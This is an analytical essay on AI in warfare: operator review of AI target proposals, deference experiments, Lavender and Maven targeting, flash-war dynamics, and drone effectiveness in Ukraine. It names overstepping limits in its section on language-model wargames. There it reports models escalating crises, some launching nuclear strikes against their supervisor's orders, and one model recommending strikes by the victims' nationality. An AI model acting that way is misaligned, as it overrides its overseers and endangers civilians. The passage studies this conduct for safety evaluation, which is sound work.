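Even ten seconds per proposal assumes that proposals arrive evenly and that the operator never looks away. In combat they would come in bunches. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of eight seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 32 seconds before the operator looks at a new proposal. An operator who needs the full ten seconds never catches up. The army must then either let targets escape or have operators review faster, and under fire it will usually want faster reviews.

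If the software is right 95% of the time, 18 of its 360 proposals each hour are wrong. An operator who catches two-thirds of those still approves six attacks on wrong targets an hour.

ARI proposes that Congress set a minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The minimum would prevent the most extreme cases, but in the example above it would still let one operator supervise 120 machines. A cap on how many proposals one person may handle per hour would protect judgement better.

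Armed forces buy these systems largely to process more targets with fewer people, so the pressure on operators follows from the systems' purpose. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used the Maven system to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but some of the hours that AI saves used to go into work that informed the final decision. An analyst who compiled a target file by hand presumably knew its weaknesses, and the officer making the decision could ask about them.

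More time would not help an operator who has no means of questioning the model's output. Human Rights Watch says operators may be in this position because the output comes without readable reasons, the data that went into the model is secret, or nobody trained them to check. The organisation also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify its targets.

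### Experiments on deference to machines

Much writing on military AI assumes that people will defer to the machine. Experiments give a more mixed picture.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft on the screen belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from a source that the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

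Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in between, and 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI seem to rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was often right, since some of the advice was correct.

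In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' model puts the rates at about 8% and 18%. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill.

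The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour one's own view over a machine's output. The figure is doubtful because the test seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who rightly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The paper describes a test limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

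Deference was much stronger in an experiment where people could not check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a series of eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Reversing the same share of answers at random would have cut accuracy to about 46%, so participants kept some judgement of their own. But they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's answer, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with.

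By contrast, machine advice made little difference to people who could see the scene for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached a patrol and produced either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, some carried wrong labels, and some had none. The labels had no significant effect, even when the researchers blurred the films for the last 27 cadets. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one about as large as the robot's.

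Skill protects people less against a machine's errors once they trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. So a machine that is nearly always right may be harder to supervise than a mediocre one, because its operators rarely see a reason to check it.

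The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and that this is a single study with clear limitations.

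The comparison shows only which source people trust more, and someone who slightly distrusts software may still fail to catch its mistakes. People may also take more care in an experiment than after months of war. In an undersea threat-detection task, tired participants became more confident in their own false alarms, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Asking operators whether they defer to the machine doesn't help much either. No participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethical decisions, mentioned following the machine blindly, but people who do so may not notice.

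### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The software erred first, and the established practice of favouring automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to an attack. A crew that believes a missile is flying at its own radar may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, with little to go on besides the symbol on its screen. It therefore has hardly any grounds for refusing, even though it has the formal authority to do so.

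The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported an Iranian fighter descending towards them. The safer conclusion is that the data were correct and people misread them, though Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off only about seven minutes before the missiles hit it.

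The captain of the Vincennes had the authority and ability to hold fire. But he had very little time, and his crew gave him wrong information about the target although the correct data were on board. A display that made it obvious the airliner was climbing might have done more to save it than another person with a veto. Human doubt about a machine can also either prevent a mistake or contribute to one. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty during the false alarm of September 1983, rightly disbelieved his warning system, while the crew of the Vincennes in effect disbelieved a system that was correct. At the time, neither Petrov nor the crew could be certain whether the machine was right.

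### Target review in Gaza

The most serious reports of nominal approval come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By his account, officers often approved a target in about 20 seconds, after checking that the target was a man. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which summarises such accounts, the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

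One officer working eight-hour days could check 37,000 names in about 26 days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than two years at ten minutes each. What the officers checked matters as much as how long they took. Confirming that a target is male exposes the program's mistake only when it has picked out a woman, not when it has confused a militant with another man who shares his name or now uses his telephone.

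The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers might attack. The military also said that it does not use AI to identify militants and that analysts must examine every target independently. Its stated principle is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Human Rights Watch has studied four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and maintains that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

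Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say it is "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, officers' use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

That explanation is only partly reassuring. If commanders set a threshold and expected officers to accept the names above it, the officers may have been following a policy they had no authority to refuse, rather than showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault then lies with senior officers. The experiment on Israeli personnel could not detect the effect of such procedures because it measured what individuals decide when the choice is theirs.

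Logs showing how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

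## How autonomy changes military decisions

Armed forces mostly hand decisions to machines when an enemy jams their radio links, when missiles arrive too fast for a person to react, or when they have more drones than pilots. Each of these pressures tends to move the human decision earlier, when people know less about the particular target.

### Jamming

An autonomous weapon can keep working when jamming cuts the link that a remotely piloted drone would need, as the defence researcher Burgess Laird notes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020).

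Jamming is a good reason to let software steer a drone, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target. It justifies letting software choose only if the enemy cuts the link before the operator has picked a target and the commander still wants the attack to go ahead. If the operator loses the video feed in the last seconds, terminal guidance, which steers the drone to the target already picked, is enough. If the feed fails earlier, the drone can turn back. The army can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The argument is strongest for a moving target deep in a jammed area, such as a missile launcher that has changed position since the drone took off. The commander must then either let the software search for the launcher or give up the attack.

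### Incoming weapons

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 67 seconds after the ship's radar detects it at 20 kilometres. At 1,000 metres a second, the missile takes 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer spends five seconds approving each shot, the approvals alone take 40 seconds. The crew therefore has to authorise the gun or missile battery to fire beforehand, then monitor it during the attack.

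That reasoning applies to defence against weapons already in flight. An attacker usually chooses when to strike and so has no such deadline. Some strategists nevertheless expect the whole battlefield to speed up. CNAS describes Chinese scholars who write of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans who write of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Each side would then feel pressure to automate because it expects the other to do so. An agreement could in principle relieve that pressure, but it could not give defenders more time to respond to an incoming missile.

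### One operator, many machines

Laird expects autonomous weapons to fight in swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap vehicles that coordinate their own movements. Such swarms would also save the cost of large rotating teams of pilots. Keeping 500 drones in the air around the clock takes 1,500 pilots working eight-hour shifts if each pilot flies one drone, but only 30 people if each directs 50.

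A person can direct many machines without letting them choose targets. A swarm can divide up a search area and avoid collisions by itself while a person approves each attack. The operator's workload depends more on the number of targets than on the number of drones, so sending ten drones against one radar requires only one decision. But when a swarm finds a hundred vehicles at once, the operator has so little time for each that approval may become a formality.

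### The decision moves back to planning

Under these pressures, people still make decisions, but they rely more on limits set before launch. Armies have long made such decisions in advance, with minefields and artillery plans, but a planner who launches a weapon that searches for targets leaves more undecided about what it will hit.

One planning decision may also govern many attacks. A pilot who mistakes a bus for an army lorry may do so once, but 200 drones with the same faulty target profile can repeat the error until somebody notices. However, engineers can correct the profile for every drone at once, which is easier than correcting the habits of 200 pilots.

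Governments may also use a weapon's autonomy settings to send political signals. In a war game that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how autonomous their forces were to show resolve. A government that did the same would be deciding how freely its weapons could fire partly to influence an opponent, and the weapons would act on that setting even if the opponent did not understand the signal.

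### Maven in the Iran war

Decision-support systems speed up the work that precedes a decision but leave the decision to the officer. American forces used one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force writes that Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified possible targets and ranked them. Anthropic's Claude added what she calls a reasoning layer, and Lattice, made by the arms company Anduril, integrated sensor data.

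American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates the larger figure to the one-month mark. By Brennan's dates, the average after the first day was about 320 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before, so the first-day total is a poor measure of what AI contributed.

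The commanders' statements about time are more direct evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, speaking of processes in general, claimed that AI cut work from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, gave the narrower example of threat intelligence, which he said used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now takes two or three seconds. Both men were describing tools their own commands use, but Conley's example is specific enough to be believable. It also concerns warning a crew, where speed has few drawbacks, rather than choosing whom to attack.

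The time people had to review each target is harder to determine. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all could hardly have reviewed each one meaningfully, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators' time for review was "exceedingly small". The Pentagon could resolve the question by publishing the number of reviewers and the times they recorded.

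On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. O'Connor cites media reports in which American officials confirmed US involvement, and which attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These causes have different remedies. If an old database entry still listed the building as military, Maven may have passed on a human error faster than anyone could catch it. If people ignored a warning, they had the information needed to stop the attack. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions nobody checks, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

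Earlier use of Maven gives little reason to think that it protects civilians by itself. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American experiments with it in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the military introduced Maven, though that alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

By July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources quoted by the news site Axios. He has said that the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Maven seems to have ended a shortage of targets, but that shortage was evidently not what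 kept the United States from the outcome it wanted.

### Whether sparing soldiers makes war likelier

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce an attacker's casualties and so make offensive wars politically easier. A government that attacked a weaker country would face less anger at home. Between equally matched countries, they expect more low-intensity conflicts, any of which might escalate.

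The argument assumes that machines replace soldiers, that soldiers' deaths restrain leaders, and that nothing else restrains them as much. Each assumption is only partly true. Russia and Ukraine have suffered enormous casualties despite using drones, and those casualties have not made Russia's government stop fighting. Voters also dislike wars for other reasons. O'Connor reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the Iran conflict had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. The near-closure of a major oil route may have mattered to those voters as much as military losses did.

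Autonomy may also add little to what rich countries can already do. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and crews have flown armed drones from another continent for more than two decades. A leader who wants to bomb a weaker country at low risk to his own side does not need a weapon that picks its own targets. Ground robots that could seize and hold a city would be a bigger change, because rich countries lose most of their soldiers during occupations.

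Removing people can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, notes that some experts think such systems do not escalate conflicts because they reduce the risk to personnel, but it concludes that they make unintended escalation more likely. The 2019 case only partly supports the first view, because a government may also send an unmanned aircraft on a provocative flight that it would not order a pilot to make.

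RAND found in a war game that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones, presumably because an enemy who kills soldiers expects their country to respond. If so, replacing a garrison with robots could make an attack on an ally more tempting and retaliation less likely. But RAND also found that an ally may not see the replacement as a weaker commitment.

The claim that autonomy would prolong wars has received less attention than the claim that it lowers the threshold for starting them, but it may be stronger. A government already at war often stops when it runs short of recruits or public patience, and machines ease both shortages, though it would still need money and factories. The lower-threshold claim is plausible for limited strikes and raids but remains a guess for large wars, because no country has yet been able to fight one mainly with machines.

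### Flash crashes and "flash wars"

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty. A large automated sell order had reached the market when traders were already nervous, and fast trading programs began buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. Each program followed its own rules, and nobody had intended the result. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

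Writers on military AI fear a similar "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the risks commonly attributed to the technology. For example, one side's air defence could mistake a patrolling drone for an attack and shoot it down. The other side's system would detect the shot and destroy the launcher, and the first side's system would return fire. The exchange would continue only if both governments had let their systems return fire without approval.

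When automated systems respond to each other's attacks, whether the exchange grows depends on how large each response is. Suppose each response is 1.1 times the size of the attack it answers, the systems respond every ten seconds, and people need five minutes to understand what is happening and intervene. There would be 30 responses in that time, and the last would be about 17 times as large as the first attack. If the systems responded once a minute, there would be only five responses, and the last would be 1.6 times as large. If each response were instead 0.9 times the size of the attack it answered, the exchange would shrink to almost nothing after 30 responses, however fast the machines were. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the systems' rules call for responses larger than the attacks they answer. Governments can choose the rules for their own systems, but neither side can be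 sure which rules the other has chosen.

The comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in some ways. A share order takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing to repeat, while a missile has to fly to its target and a launcher runs out of missiles. Most weapons, including nuclear ones, are also not set to fire automatically whenever a nearby battery does. A flash war would probably start as a violent local clash, which would end when the weapons in the area were used up.

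In other ways the comparison understates the danger. A stock exchange can stop all trading, and in 2010 the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile armies have no common authority that can stop the fighting, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Traders also mostly want the market to survive, whereas an enemy may deliberately feed false signals to a defence system. The local clash might last only minutes, but leaders who learned of it afterwards would have to decide whether it had been an accident.

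Laird's essay for RAND describes dangers that could arise even if machines never fight each other unattended. A government that expects a sudden attack at machine speed may strike first. Military action may move too fast for diplomacy. A weapon programmed to exploit every opening could treat an enemy's deliberate pause as a chance to attack. His most concrete example is a NATO swarm that attacks air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, to drive back an invasion. Russia might think the swarm was preparing the way for an attack on its nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same radars and command posts. But a fast conventional air campaign with pilots could cause the same fear, so autonomy would add to this danger but not create it.

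No flash war is known to have happened, but this is only weakly reassuring because opposing armies have rarely had automatic systems facing each other with permission to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as governments learn more about these systems and gain experience with them, but the most useful experience would come from the kind of crisis governments want to avoid.

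### War games with human players

Researchers use war games partly because they lack real cases. In a 2020 RAND game, human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems and decided how much those systems could do on their own. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

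The RAND game shows that people given such forces and rules can lose control of a crisis, but not how often that would happen. The game's designers decided how the automated forces would react, so some of the escalation may have come from their assumptions about the machines. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since used language models as players in wargames. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as leaders of invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *Position*, report that all five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. A 2025 study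 by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. All these models are now obsolete, so the studies are mainly useful as a starting point for later work.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) attracted the most attention of any study. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

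In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
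|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidents, so it overstates how often the models chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and since Payne's totals include them at the top of the scale, they may also have raised some of the figures lower on the scale.

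Accidents are a weaker explanation for why no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines also seemed to increase nuclear use. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

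The scenarios also gave the models reasons to keep going. In one, the player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant personality. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, found that such details may determine the result. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear states. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, that side was explicitly told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

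League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve but contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to win may draw out habits learned from the training texts. League and Dawson propose to test this by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the menu.

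RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, and it uses single questions instead of a game. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the stakes, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%.

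The rate below 2% is a share of answers, while Payne's 95% is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. This difference in counting therefore accounts for much of the gap. The rest probably arises because Payne's players had a game to win and an opponent who hit back.

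The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted such a model once would not know whether a second try would give the opposite advice. Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies.

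Smaller tests suggest that wording matters too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), an informal test of newer models, Fitoussi asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side and kill 1,000 on the enemy's. It chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a result for one model may not hold for others, even from the same company.

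### From simulated leaders to real governments

None of these experiments shows what a government would do in a nuclear crisis. Real leaders can stall, call an ally, ask for better intelligence or make a private offer, and most of the simulations leave out some or all of these options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers on a sample of questions, the models did so in 19% of escalation cases, often to combine options or attach conditions. Panda and Reddie argue that a game between models provides data about models, not about the people who still control nuclear weapons.

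Human war games have a related problem, because their players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson think that games push people towards action more than reality does. Comparing models with human players therefore shows whether models act like people in a game, who may act differently in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite an earlier US–China game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

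The simulations are more informative about the advice a government might receive. Claude was already part of a targeting system in the Iran war. If military staff ask a model for options, it may propose a nuclear threat more often than their own analysts would. Whether this would change a decision depends on how officials treat the advice, which a game between two models cannot measure. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games with language models should for now be used to find faults in systems that advise decision-makers, and should not inform military plans without a safety case that outsiders can audit. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and record how often the advice changed what they did.

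## What limits the effect of AI and robots on war

Better advice and faster decisions matter in war only if the weapons then have the intended effect. A drone has to reach its target and do enough damage, and the enemy must be unable to replace or work around the loss. Because so much can go wrong, some scholars and soldiers expect AI and robots to change war less, or more slowly, than enthusiasts think.

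Drones misidentify targets and lose their way without satellite navigation, and ground robots get stuck on rough terrain. Better software could reduce these problems, but other limits would largely remain even if the software were perfect. Batteries run down, small drones can carry only small bombs, factories run short of parts, and someone has to bring up ammunition and hold captured ground. The enemy also adapts, and a government may have political aims that destroying targets does not achieve.

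The two kinds of limits overlap a little. AI may help engineers design a better battery, but an army can't benefit until a factory has made it in large numbers. Software can also steady a drone in wind, but no software can make its camera see through fog.

### A drone's chance of success

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone reaches its area with probability 0.5, finds a target there with probability 0.8, aims correctly with probability 0.8, and disables what it hits with probability 0.6. The drone must succeed at every step, so its chance of disabling a target is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 19%. Even if every drone reached its area, the chance would only double to 38%.

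| What improves | Chance that one drone disables a target | Drones needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 11 |
| Finding and aiming become perfect | 30% | 7 |
| The warhead always disables what it hits | 32% | 6 |
| No drone is lost on the way | 38% | 5 |
| Finding, aiming and the journey all become perfect | 60% | 3 |

Even if every drone reached its target and hit it, four in ten would still fail because the warhead is too small. But cutting the number of drones an army needs for a job from eleven to three is a large saving, so "only double" may understate the improvement.

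The last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false. A single jammer may stop every drone in an area. If the 0.5 is the chance that the jammer is off, sending more drones cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. Software that lets drones fly without a radio link would then be far more useful than the table indicates.

### Hit rates and casualties in Ukraine

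The most detailed public figures for one unit come from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate drops to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

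Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties. Without it, the hit rate would have been about 62%, if those drones had done as well as the rest. In about another 10% of sorties, the drone reached the target but its warhead did not explode, which no guidance software would have fixed.

Jajcay's team also mostly attacked targets that another weapon had already hit. A sortie cost about $500 and took 15 minutes, while a mortar shell cost less than $100 and could land within five minutes. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved something no other weapon could have. One team's record may not be typical, and Jajcay blames some of the failures on commanders who ordered flights into known jamming. By contrast, Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% for the Lancet, a larger and much more expensive loitering munition, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, though Russia had an incentive to overstate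 the figure.

Even a modest hit rate produces heavy casualties when an army launches enough drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 25 October 2026. Officials check a video of each hit, which makes the figure more reliable than an estimate. However, the ministry is a party to the war, and a video does not always show how badly someone was hurt.

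The share of casualties that drones cause is less certain. Jajcay thought the common figure of 60% to 70% was broadly accurate in 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) puts it at around 80% for small drones. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, claimed in September that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. Counts that rely on video probably overstate the drones' share somewhat, because drones film their own attacks and artillery shells do not.

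The ministry's monthly figures varied surprisingly little over the year, from a low of about 900 casualties a day in June to a high of about 1,130 in April. Both sides were improving their drones throughout, so something other than drone technology was probably limiting the number, perhaps how many Russian soldiers came into the open.

Weather made a more visible difference. On 13 November, Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers that day, down 36% from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*), although the attack should have given them more targets.

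### What better software could relax

In August 2025, experienced Ukrainian pilots disliked terminal guidance software, which they called "pixel lock". Jack Watling of the London defence institute RUSI interviewed them for *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025). One weapons officer said his pilots would never use it while they still had a video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It worked well mainly against targets with a regular outline, such as air-defence systems and antennas. Yet by early 2026 both armies were using such software in combat.

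An argument that relies on what software cannot do today may be out of date within months. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

Robots may improve more slowly than the programs in those forecasts because many robots have to learn from physical trials. Vision of Humanity reports that Stanford University's AI Index found AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. That result is more relevant to some military jobs than to others. Dressing a wound or clearing a jammed gun, like housework, requires a robot to handle objects in unpredictable positions, while carrying ammunition along a track is much simpler.

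Ground robots seem to be progressing fastest at driving. The Ukrainian maker Tencore says its AI drove robots along a 17-hour front-line route, the first such operation in the world (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Weeks earlier, the company had described its first combat mission as "maybe" a world first, without naming the unit, so the claim deserves some caution. Ground robots can also work without much autonomy. Watling found that drivers steered them remotely from a brigade's rear area, because a two-second video delay is tolerable at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, whereas an FPV pilot with the same delay would probably crash.

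Software may help more by increasing the number of drones in the air than by improving their aim. Watling observed that Ukrainian drone crews could already see far more targets than they could hit. Small Wars Journal describes FPV drones as manpower-intensive because they need highly skilled pilots. In Jajcay's sector, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of radio frequencies, and a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Drones that could fly without a radio link or a pilot for each one would ease both constraints.

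### Batteries, payloads and factories

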